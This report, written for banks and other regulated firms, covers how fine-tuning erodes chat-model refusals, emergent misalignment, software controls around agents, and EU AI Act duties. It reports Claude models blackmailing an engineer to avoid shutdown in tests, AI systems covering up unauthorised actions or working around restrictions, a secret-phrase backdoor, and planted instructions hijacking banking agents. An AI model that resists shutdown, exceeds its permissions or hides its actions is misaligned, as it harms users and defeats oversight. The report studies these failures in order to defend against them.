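Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a firm that fine-tunes one may lose some of those refusals, even if its training data is ordinary (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, and then gave it 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the replies, and the share with the worst rating rose from 5.5% before fine-tuning to 31.8% after it. For Meta's Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fraud and economic harm were among the categories in which both models' refusals consistently weakened most, which is a concern for banks.

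Both models are now obsolete, but the effect persists in later ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) reports on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

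The kind of data made a large difference. Cao and colleagues trained seven of the models with LoRA, three times on each of five datasets, using only 1,600 examples each time. Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened refusals in all 21 runs, a second general set in 18, and a set of coding instructions in 15. School maths problems weakened them in three runs, all with the same model, and medical exam questions in none. Going by these results, a bank that trains an agent to sort complaints into fixed categories probably runs less risk than one that trains it to write helpful replies to whatever customers ask.

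Relying on this pattern would be unwise, however. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same collection of medical exam questions substantially weakened refusals in Llama 3.1-8B, even though the model's refusals survived when Cao and colleagues trained it on those questions. The two studies tested refusals with different sets of harmful requests and may have trained the model differently. A hospital cannot know in advance which result its own training will resemble.

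Results for finished medical models are also mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) gave models controlling a simulated hospital robot 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. It compared 14 medical models, including versions of MedGemma and Meditron3, with the general models they were built on. Some had become safer and several less safe, with no significant benefit overall. The choice of base model mattered far more. Among all 72 models in the study, the median proprietary model violated medical ethics in 23.7% of cases, compared with 72.8% for the median open-weight model. A hospital that picks an open-weight model to keep patient records on site may therefore start from a much less safe one.

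A card-dispute agent will rarely get a request as blatant as these. But a caller might ask it for another customer's address, or for help wording a false claim, and the bank would want it to refuse. These experiments tested refusals of plainly harmful requests, so the bank cannot tell from them whether its agent will still escalate a doubtful claim.

### How refusals weaken, and how to protect them

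Qi and colleagues suggested that a fine-tuned model might forget its safety training. Cao and colleagues tested one version of this idea, that the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For each original model, they fitted a simple classifier that separates the two kinds of request using the numbers the model computes internally, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

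At the end of the user's request, the classifier still worked almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last position before the answer begins, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and the classifier typically missed 39% of them in the versions with weakened refusals. So the model still contains the information that a request is harmful, but this information no longer leads as reliably to a refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar view through a more mathematical argument. It argues that harmless training disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model.

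This means that repairing a model need not involve teaching it again what is harmful. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the internal direction associated with refusing from the original model into the fine-tuned model's weights. Another approach restricts how the weights can change during fine-tuning. With the method in *RefusalGuard*, Llama 3.1-8B still refused about 95% of harmful requests after training on general instructions, compared with 61% to 66% after ordinary LoRA. The restriction slightly reduced its performance on the task it was learning.

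LoRA is itself a mild restriction, and it seems to weaken a model's safeguards somewhat less than training all its weights. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the original Llama 3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on the same three instruction datasets, it complied with 34% to 59% when trained with LoRA and 53% to 84% when all its weights were trained. A bank that chose LoRA to save memory would also have limited this increase, but would not have come close to preventing it.

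Adding safety examples to the training data is simpler, and a bank can do it even when a supplier holds the weights. Early results were modest. Qi and colleagues mixed 250 examples of refusals into the Alpaca dataset and cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, still far worse than before fine-tuning. Badly chosen refusals can also impair agents. Kovalenko and Redchych found that stock refusals in training data can teach a small model to stop using its tools.

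### Bad advice and broad misbehaviour

The training data discussed so far were harmless, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues then produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. In some of their experiments, models with only 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost perfectly coherent. Even a tiny LoRA adapter could produce the effect.

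At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on a larger scale in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They then fine-tuned the model on one type of answer at a time and tested it with 44 prompts from outside the training data. Training on wrong answers made the model misaligned in every field, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

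Wang and colleagues explain why fine-tuning a model on bad advice about cars can lead it to suggest bank robbery. In their account, the model has already learned from its original training text to write as many kinds of character, including crooks. Fine-tuning then reinforces any change that makes the wrong answers more probable. One easy change is to shift the model towards a character who would give bad advice, which also makes that character's other habits more likely to appear.

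To test the explanation, the researchers broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for ones that had become more active after the bad training. The feature that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original model misbehave, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models misbehave less. This is good evidence that the feature helps to cause the problem, but it is not a full account, because different datasets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour and none matched a single feature.

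*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the damage varies a good deal from question to question. The original model's internal activity on a question partly predicted how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. None of the training schedules the researchers tried taught the narrow task equally well and left the model better behaved.

### How bad does a firm's data have to be?

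Researchers deliberately made the data in these experiments bad, and few firms have data like it. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed good and bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong, or once three quarters of the code was insecure. They also tried ordinary text written by people, which produced some misaligned answers, but only where the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to start with. *Activation Oracles* (2025) diluted Turner and colleagues' bad advice with an equal amount of ordinary conversation and trained six models on the mixtures. Five showed almost no broad misalignment, but the sixth, trained on risky financial advice, showed it 18% of the time.

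A bank whose staff decided 3% of disputes wrongly, for assorted reasons, has an error rate well below these levels. The old habit of waiting for a police report is a more consistent error, but it looks more like bureaucracy than malice, so it may well teach the agent only that one bad habit. Training a sales agent on recorded calls from a period when the firm was mis-selling a product would be more worrying, because much of that advice might be bad in the same way. None of these experiments used an archive like that.

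Keeping wrong examples below a quarter of the training data is not a reliable safeguard either. Wang and colleagues point out that deliberate data poisoning has succeeded with much smaller shares. When they trained on their own health data, the model's feature linked to shady characters was more active with only 5% of the examples wrong, although the behaviour tests found no problem.

Filtering would have to catch wrong answers, which is harder than catching offensive ones. Three automatic tools that Qi and colleagues tested in 2023 each flagged between 4% and 17% of a set of openly harmful requests. Newer tools should do better, but they would still miss a polite, subtly wrong answer about repaying a loan, so someone who knows the subject has to read the answers. Reading several thousand card disputes would take weeks of staff time, though the bank could start with the cases where a customer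 complained or a manager reversed the decision.

A model that goes wrong in this way can be corrected with little further training. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. Training it instead on 120 correct answers about health, a different field, reduced the rate to 0.5%. Some other kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original level even after longer training, and a firm has to notice the problem before it can retrain the model.

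### Does good training carry over to new situations?

A bank cannot write a training example for every situation its agent will meet, so the agent has to apply what it learns from one case to others. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Anthropic, and two of its reports from 2026 seem at first to disagree.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why earlier Claude models, acting as agents with access to a company's email in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools and did not carry over well to an agent that could act. The finding is relevant to any firm that turns a well-behaved chat model into an agent.

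Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in dilemmas similar to those used to test it. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also included the AI's reasoning about its values and why it should act as it did, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such answers reduced it to about 1%.

A very different dataset worked just as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice, without using tools or having anything of its own at stake. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader audit than those trained on cases resembling the test. The quality of the answers was crucial, and the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's written principles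 more closely.

In another experiment, training on documents about those principles, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can also change the effect of later training, so that two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values depending on which principles the earlier documents described. A bank that fine-tuned models from two suppliers on the same dispute examples might see a similar difference.

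Lindsey was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training carried over poorly to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such cases. Their success came from better data and much trial and error. They warn that other organisations may not get the same results and that their tests cover a limited set of situations.

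Later events also support Lindsey. Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model released from Opus 4.5 onwards, yet Lindsey lists recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorised actions. The methods may have made such incidents rarer, but they did not prevent them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner can fairly reply that their improvements carried over to new tests, but each of those tests was for a fault the researchers had already named.

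Most firms will get results closer to the weaker ones in this evidence. A bank's records typically show what staff decided but seldom explain why in any detail, so training on them resembles the method that achieved only a drop from 22% to 15%. The bank could ask staff to write out their reasons for a few hundred difficult cases. This would cost little, though Kutasov and colleagues tested ethical dilemmas rather than card disputes.

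### What a firm can infer from a passed test

A test result applies to one particular set of weights. When Cao and colleagues repeated training runs and changed only the random starting point, the rate of harmful compliance typically differed by 5 percentage points and in one case by 26. For 4 of the 40 combinations of model and data, some repeats met their definition of weakened refusals and others did not. A bank that retrains its agent every quarter therefore has to test it each time, even if it follows the same procedure. Shorter training does not remove the need to test, because much of the damage had already appeared after an eighth of a run.

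Some faults can go undetected in a test of any reasonable length. Qi and colleagues trained a model to behave well unless a request contained a secret phrase. On the ordinary test, 4.2% of its answers got the worst score for harm, compared with 63.3% when the phrase was added. Someone has to plant such a fault on purpose, so it matters mostly when a bank uses a model or data from a source it has little reason to trust. According to Lindsey, newer models can also do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading an agent's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to.

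Passing a test means least when the test resembles the training data. If a bank trains its agent on 4,000 old disputes and tests it on another 500 from the same files, it learns how the agent handles familiar disputes. The bank should also test cases unlike any in the files, such as a customer who seems to be acting under pressure, a complaint that mixes two accounts, or a message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions. If staff then add those cases to the training data, they need new ones for the next test.

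If the agent does well on both kinds of case, the bank can reasonably expect this version, with the same instructions and tools, to make errors on similar disputes at about the measured rate. That may be enough to let it credit $180 without asking anyone. It would not justify removing the $500 ceiling or letting the agent refuse claims by itself, because those limits cover cases the test left out.

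## Which controls are placed around the model, and how well do they work?

A bank can use software to restrict an agent's access, check each action, cap its spending and shut it off, and can assign staff to handle the cases the agent should not decide. In tests, action checks have prevented most violations of rules that a program can verify against the firm's records. They are much less effective against actions that follow every rule but are still wrong, or when the agent skips a required step.

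### Why some rules belong in software

Training and instructions make a model more likely to follow a rule but cannot guarantee that it will. If training cut violations of the $500 ceiling to one dispute in a thousand, a bank handling 200 disputes a day would still expect a violation about every five working days. Payment software that compares the amount with $500 always gives the same result for the same amount.

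Violations can also go unnoticed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested agents at a simulated airline help desk, where the booking tools carried out any correctly formatted request, even one that airline policy forbade. With GPT-4o mini, an older small model, 78% of failures left a wrong booking record and produced no error message. The model completed 29.6% of tasks on an average attempt but only 8.0% on all five attempts, so one success was poor evidence that the next attempt would succeed.

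The researchers then added four checks that read the booking database before each change and rejected any change that broke a specific rule. Average success rose to 42.0%, and success on all five attempts rose to 26.0%. With the newer GPT-5.2, average success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that experiment. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy rules out. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The check used the booking record instead of the customer's claims. Reminding the model of the rule would probably not have helped, because it already had the rule but was applying it to false information.

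A program can enforce only some rules. It can check whether a credit exceeds $500 or whether a complaint arrived within 60 days of the statement, but not whether an investigation was reasonable. For that, the bank still depends on its staff and the model's training. A program also enforces a rule exactly as written, including any mistakes.

### The card dispute, layer by layer

In the example of the customer's $180 complaint, the bank gives the agent its own login, so that the logs show which actions were the agent's, and attaches permissions to that login. *ActGov* (2026) describes a system that grants an agent only the tools its current task needs and then tests each proposed call against security rules. For this dispute, the agent could read the customer's transactions, request the sales receipt and propose a credit to her account, but could not change her address or credit anyone else.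 Sure points out that the same limits have to apply to document search, because the passages closest in meaning to a query may include some the agent isn't allowed to use.

When the agent proposes the credit, ordinary software checks the proposal. It might confirm that the account belongs to the customer in the open case, that the amount matches a payment she disputed, and that the bank has not already refunded it. It should check these facts against the bank's records, not the agent's summary of the case. If any of them is false, the software blocks the credit and tells the agent why, so the agent can try something else. The bank also has to decide what happens if the check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the action go ahead, so that a software fault would not block legitimate work. For payments, however, a bank would normally hold the credit until a person has looked at it.

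The credit must then fit within the bank's spending limits, including the limit on the daily total. If the agent normally pays out about $24,000 a day, a daily limit of $40,000 would leave room for busy days and stop a run of mistaken $180 credits after 222 of them. An hourly limit would stop the run sooner.

Claims above $500 go to an employee for approval, as do all proposed refusals. Lowering the threshold would limit the size of mistakes but take more staff time. No threshold covers problems that are hard to define in advance, such as a customer who seems to be under pressure, so these reach staff only if the agent recognises them. When the agent escalates a case, it should pass on the evidence it has gathered and the bank's deadline, because the ten business days keep running while the case waits in a queue.

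The bank can monitor the agent across many cases by tracking how often it pays or escalates, how often the checks block it and how often staff reverse its decisions. A sudden change in any of these may mean that the supplier has altered the model or that someone has edited the policy documents. These figures will not reveal a complaint that the agent filed as a routine question, so staff need to read a random sample of the messages filed that way. If 2% of those messages are really complaints, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one.

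If something looks wrong, the bank suspends the agent's access to the payment system. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, since Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's models sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The agent can still collect evidence and draft letters for staff to check, provided the fault doesn't affect those tasks.

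Disputes keep arriving during a suspension, and the legal deadlines still apply. If the agent normally handles 200 disputes a day and the staff can handle 60, a three-day suspension leaves 420 cases waiting. The bank needs a fallback process for these cases. For instance, ordinary software could issue a provisional credit in any case about to reach its tenth business day, which extends the staff's deadline. A bank without a fallback process may hesitate to suspend a faulty agent.

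### Turning a written policy into checks

Someone has to turn policies into checks, and a large bank may have hundreds of pages of policy. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model turn written policies into draft rules, which ordinary software then tested and repaired. In a simulated airline like the one Reddy and colleagues used, the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. (On a looser reading of the rule about asking customers to confirm, the starting share was 36.8%.) In a simulated shop, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Once the rules are in place, each check takes microseconds and needs no language model.

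The software had to repair or reject 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the draft shop rules. One draft turned an instruction to authenticate customers first into a ban on using any tool until the customer had been authenticated. The ban included the two tools used for authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point. A much stronger language model also produced some faulty rules.

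Other faults appear only in use. Yu and colleagues replayed the rules against records of an agent that had worked without them. One rule from the development stage had looked sound but would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in successful runs. A bank could similarly test a new check on a few months of past disputes before letting it block anything.

### Separating a proposal from permission to act

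Permission can also go out of date. Suppose the bank approves the $180 credit on Monday and the shop refunds the customer on Tuesday. If the bank pays on Wednesday because of Monday's approval, she gets her money twice.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Is Not Authority*, designed a system for financial market agents that treats the model's output as a proposal. Software turns the proposal into a structured request that specifies the exact action, its scope and the evidence that this kind of action requires. To quote a fee, for example, the agent needs the current fee schedule and the customer's current pricing tier. If some evidence is missing or stale, the software reduces what the agent may do, perhaps from quoting a figure to explaining how fees work in general. If a proposed live trade has no estimate of trading costs, the software changes it to a simulated trade.

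If everything is in order, the software issues a temporary permit, which the paper calls a receipt, for that one action. The system that sends the message or places the trade checks the permit again just before acting, using current market and account data. A permit for one step cannot be used for another, so a permit that reserves money for a trade does not authorise the trade. In the card dispute, the second check would find the shop's refund and stop the payment.

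To test the design, the researchers wrote 616 cases, each with the decision their rules should produce. Under the full rules, 587 of these should be refused. A simple checklist approved 294 of the 587, a version that checked permits only when issuing them approved 61, and the full version approved none. A separate prototype made the same decisions as the full version in all 616 cases.

The full version could hardly have missed a perfect score, because Tang and colleagues wrote the rules and the correct answers together. They accept that the result does not measure safety. The inputs were structured data, so the test does not show how well the system would interpret a real model's output. The 61 cases do show why a second check is useful, although the researchers designed many of them to show this.

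Tang and colleagues' examples from real use are stronger evidence of the problem than of their solution. An earlier customer-service agent at a cryptocurrency platform repeated an answer that no longer suited the conversation, quoted a general fee to a customer whose account had a different one, and moved a case forward with no route to a human. The platform's existing controls caught none of these errors. Tang and colleagues worked out afterwards what their design would have done in each case. The part of their design that checks replies has since handled real customers' requests on the platform. An internal team that had not built it reviewed it favourably, but the paper gives no figures. The parts that control trades and risk policies remain prototypes.

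The design protects only actions that pass through it, so any payment route a firm leaves outside it is unprotected. It may also reject legitimate requests that it cannot interpret. The prototype does not yet prevent the same permit from being used twice for the same action, and a bank would have to fix this before a repeated request could safely reach its payment system.

### Better controls or a better model?

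*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) compared better controls with stronger models in simulated health and finance work, which could help a firm with a limited budget choose between them. The study used three of Meta's Llama models, each in two settings. In the weak setting, the agent had poor instructions and reference material, loosely defined tools and few guardrails. The full setting improved all of these and added evidence of governance, such as monitoring and approval. The study ran the twelve combinations of field, model and setting through 10,000 conversational turns full of deliberate traps. The table gives the share of turns in which the agent made a serious error.

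| Model | Weak setting | Full setting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 98.44% | 52.13% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 49.79% | 0.54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.98% | 0.84% |

In Bousetouane's results, the full setting cut errors about as much as moving from the smallest model to the middle one. The full setting cut them by an average of 48 percentage points, from 65.74% to 17.84%, and the change of model cut them by 50 points, from 75.28% to 25.16%. Moving from the middle model to Maverick made almost no difference. Bousetouane concludes that the setting had the largest effect, but a better reading is that a firm needs a model above some minimum level of ability and that, once it has one, improving the setting helps far more than buying a slightly stronger model.

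The smallest model still failed in more than half of the turns with everything else in place. This should concern a bank that plans to save money with a small model, though Bousetouane did not test one fine-tuned for its task. High marks for compliance and governance did not make up for the weakness. In health, they helped the smallest model in the full setting score 80 out of 100 on the study's readiness index, but it failed a separate test. A finance agent using the middle model also scored 80 and passed that test.

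The full setting changed the instructions, documents, tools and guardrails together, so these results don't show how much the controls contributed. The error rates are far higher than a firm should expect in ordinary use, because the tests used traps to provoke mistakes. All three models are well behind the best current ones. Bousetouane also works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software ran the tests. Other language models did the marking.

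Evidence from working firms is more limited. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zafin, a company that makes software for banks, uses agents to change its own products. All the authors work for Zafin. Each agent has an identity in the staff directory and the minimum access its job requires. People can review the work when it arrives, when the agent has a plan and when it has a result. If an agent encounters something ambiguous, it pauses until a person answers.

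Zafin's developers and their team leaders estimated that the agents saved 53% of the effort across 49 software changes. People had to step in an average of 2.9 times per change. Daya and colleagues call these results descriptive and say they do not establish a causal gain in productivity. The study also had no comparison group working without the controls, so it cannot show what the controls prevented. Zafin's engineers can test and reverse a software change before customers see it, which is much harder with a wrongly refused refund.

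### Wrong actions that pass every check

The simplest failure is a mistaken action that the rules permit. If the customer made the $180 payment and forgot it, a credit to her account still passes every check described above. Yu and colleagues found a version of this in simulated banking tasks where attackers had planted false instructions. Their rules stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 runs the agent wrongly sent money to a payee the policy allowed.

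Checks on an agent's actions also miss required steps that the agent skips. *CXBench* (2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in fields including banking, health care and utilities. In one example, two agents file a card dispute correctly, but one skips a required step in the conversation. The models reached the right outcome in 69.29% of runs, but did so while following the required process in only 13.81%. *STAGE* (2026) found an even wider gap on a bank's own card-dispute procedures. On the long procedures, ordinary agents avoided forbidden actions and reached the right ending in 72% to 77% of runs, but never completed every required step. A bank could catch many such omissions with software that keeps a case open until every required step is recorded.

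An agent can do harm with words alone. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although none of the agent's tools can issue one. Permissions prevent the payment, but the agent can still tell the customer that the money is coming. The bank would then have to honour the promise or explain why it will not. Software can hold back any message that mentions a credit until the credit appears in the payment system, but it will miss some messages that are worded unusually.

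Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Spending limits catch repeated small credits, but not an agent that keeps asking a customer for one more document. Each request looks reasonable, but if the customer gives up, the bank has in effect refused her claim without the employee approval that a refusal requires. *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by comparing the whole conversation with a map of the procedure to determine which actions the current stage allows. Because a language model makes the comparison, the method can catch things that a fixed rule would miss, but it can also introduce new kinds of mistakes.

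### Limits that are too tight

A check that blocks too much can make an agent useless. When Reddy and colleagues reviewed their airline checks, the cancellation check had blocked 161 actions, all correctly, while the baggage check had blocked 42, only two of them correctly. Agents also do not always recover from a block. In one task, the agent repeatedly triggered the same check and failed all five attempts. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites another study in which generic rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

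In the banking tasks, Yu and colleagues used rules that allowed payments only to people the customer had named or had paid before. The rules stopped the attacks, but they also stopped an agent from paying a legitimate bill, because the payee's account number appeared only on the bill. When there was no attack, the agent completed 79.2% of the tasks without the rules and 70.8% with them. With only 16 tasks, that drop could be due to chance, but the rules did block the bill payment. An agent used mainly to pay bills would need a different rule, perhaps one that asks the customer to confirm new payees.

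A bank will eventually hear about a wrongful payment, but it may never hear about a credit that a check wrongly blocked. Its staff therefore need to review a sample of blocked actions as well as completed ones. If most of the blocked credits turn out to be correct, the bank should rewrite the check. Raising the $500 ceiling would not help, since these credits were already below it.

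## What legal duties follow when a firm fine-tunes or updates a model?

Approval normally covers one version of a system for one purpose, so a firm that retrains its agent may be running an unapproved version. The firm's legal duties usually depend more on what the system is for than on how much training it has done. In the EU, a change can also make a firm that only uses an AI system its legal provider, which carries much heavier duties. In the US, the maker of a medical device may need new clearance unless the regulator agreed to the change in advance.

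### High-risk uses in the EU

The EU AI Act's strictest requirements apply only to high-risk systems and cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy. A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, so the same model can be used in both a high-risk system and an ordinary one. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of high-risk uses, including credit scoring, safety components in critical infrastructure and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

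In finance, the high-risk category covers systems that assess whether individuals are creditworthy, with an exception for detecting fraud. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Commission does not extend this exception to money-laundering checks, though such checks usually fall outside the category because they don't assess creditworthiness. Models that calculate how much capital a bank needs against its loans also typically fall outside it, unless the bank uses the same system to score borrowers. A European version of the card-dispute agent would therefore probably not be high-risk, even though it decides whether people get their money back.

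In energy, the category covers safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and heating. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the term. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only to optimise performance does not count. EnergyGPT, which answers engineers' questions, would be outside the category. Chehade and Zhu's model for switching off power lines is harder to classify. Relieving an overload sounds like optimisation, but a utility would struggle to argue that the model's failure would endanger nobody, because a bad plan could black out a hospital.

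In health, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if device law also requires an outside body to assess the product. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. An agent that only books appointments is not a medical device. Systems that triage emergency patients are high-risk under a separate heading.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the July amendment postponed them.

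| Use | High-risk? | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring individuals for credit | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components in energy supply | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | Yes | August 2, 2028 |
| Detecting financial fraud | No | – |
| Handling card disputes | Probably not | – |

The delay arose partly because the technical standards were late. A firm that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply, but only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month. The guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the final version is due by the end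 of the year. Device makers may eventually have less to comply with, because by August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection and the AI Act's requirements can be limited.

The amendment also gives firms a reason to delay updating their models, even to correct errors. A high-risk system already on the EU market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A bank could launch a credit-scoring agent in November 2027 and leave it unchanged for years, but if it fine-tuned the model in 2028, it might have to meet every requirement at once. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

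### How a user becomes a provider

The Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work and has fewer duties, mainly to follow the provider's instructions, oversee the system and monitor it. A bank that downloads an open model and builds its own credit-scoring agent is the provider from the start. Under Article 25, a firm that begins with someone else's system becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

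Suppose that in 2028 a European bank buys an agent that its supplier sells for answering questions about accounts. The bank fine-tunes the agent's model on 50,000 past loan files and starts using it to score new applicants. The agent is now a high-risk system and the bank is its provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a company uses a general chat system to build a tool that ranks job applicants. That company becomes a provider without changing the chat system, and the bank could also have become one just by writing new instructions for the agent.

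As provider, the bank must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the high-risk requirements. For credit scoring, the bank does this itself. A company whose medical device needs outside assessment must satisfy an independent organisation called a notified body, so any new assessment triggered by a change is likely to take longer.

Indirect uses are harder to classify, such as when loan officers might ask a general assistant to summarise applicants' files and then make the decisions themselves. Schnurr finds the legal position unclear when recruitment staff use an assistant this way, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, but not if they profile individuals, so the exemption is little help to a bank whose assistant rates applicants.

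An agent might also end up performing a high-risk use that nobody chose. An employee could ask a general assistant to clear a backlog of loan applications, and it might begin by ranking the applicants. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines cover agents that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. Schnurr doubts that Article 25 works well for a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, and asks whether the supplier or the user should then be responsible. A bank can avoid much of this problem by denying the assistant permission to open loan files, which it would need to rank applicants.

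Under the amended Article 25, the original supplier must give the new provider adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. Authorities can fine a supplier that fails to do so. But these duties do not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so the bank should read the contract before it starts tuning.

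However, a supplier cannot necessarily avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the newsletter datalawgy, the exclusion is insufficient if the supplier's marketing or examples promote those uses. If the supplier in this example had advertised its agent for credit decisions, the agent would have been high-risk before the bank made any changes to it.

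### Which updates count as substantial

A firm that updates an already high-risk system must work out whether the update is a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's assessed purpose. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. Schnurr notes that under the EU's general product guidance, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect.

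Fine-tuning a credit model on newer applications could qualify as a substantial modification if it changed the model's accuracy for different groups. Suppose an update raised overall accuracy from 90% to 92% but lowered it from 88% to 81% for applicants under 25. A regulator might well call that update substantial, but a bank that checked only overall accuracy would see an improvement. Adding a tool, loosening a filter or changing who reviews the agent's decisions can also affect compliance, even if the weights stay the same.

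The Act sets no numerical threshold for a substantial change, and in June 2026 the Commission had yet to issue its guidance. Schnurr recommends that the guidance list changes that do and do not count, as existing guidance on medical device software does. He would normally exempt routine updates, perhaps with a periodic check on whether many small changes have added up to a large one. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared, and they would benefit from a permissive rule. The periodic check is still a good idea, since a bank that retrains its model every quarter could end up with one very different from the version it assessed without ever making a large change.

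### The compute test for general-purpose models

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT and Llama already apply. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model takes on duties of this kind only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

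Firms often don't know how much computation the developer used to train the original model. The law firm Freshfields explains that firms that can't estimate it either should use a threshold of one third of 10²³ operations, or one third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models.

The bank's fine-tuning comes nowhere near either figure. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, two to compute the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. If the 50,000 loan files average 2,000 fragments each, they contain 100 million. One pass through them with a model of 8 billion weights takes

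6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

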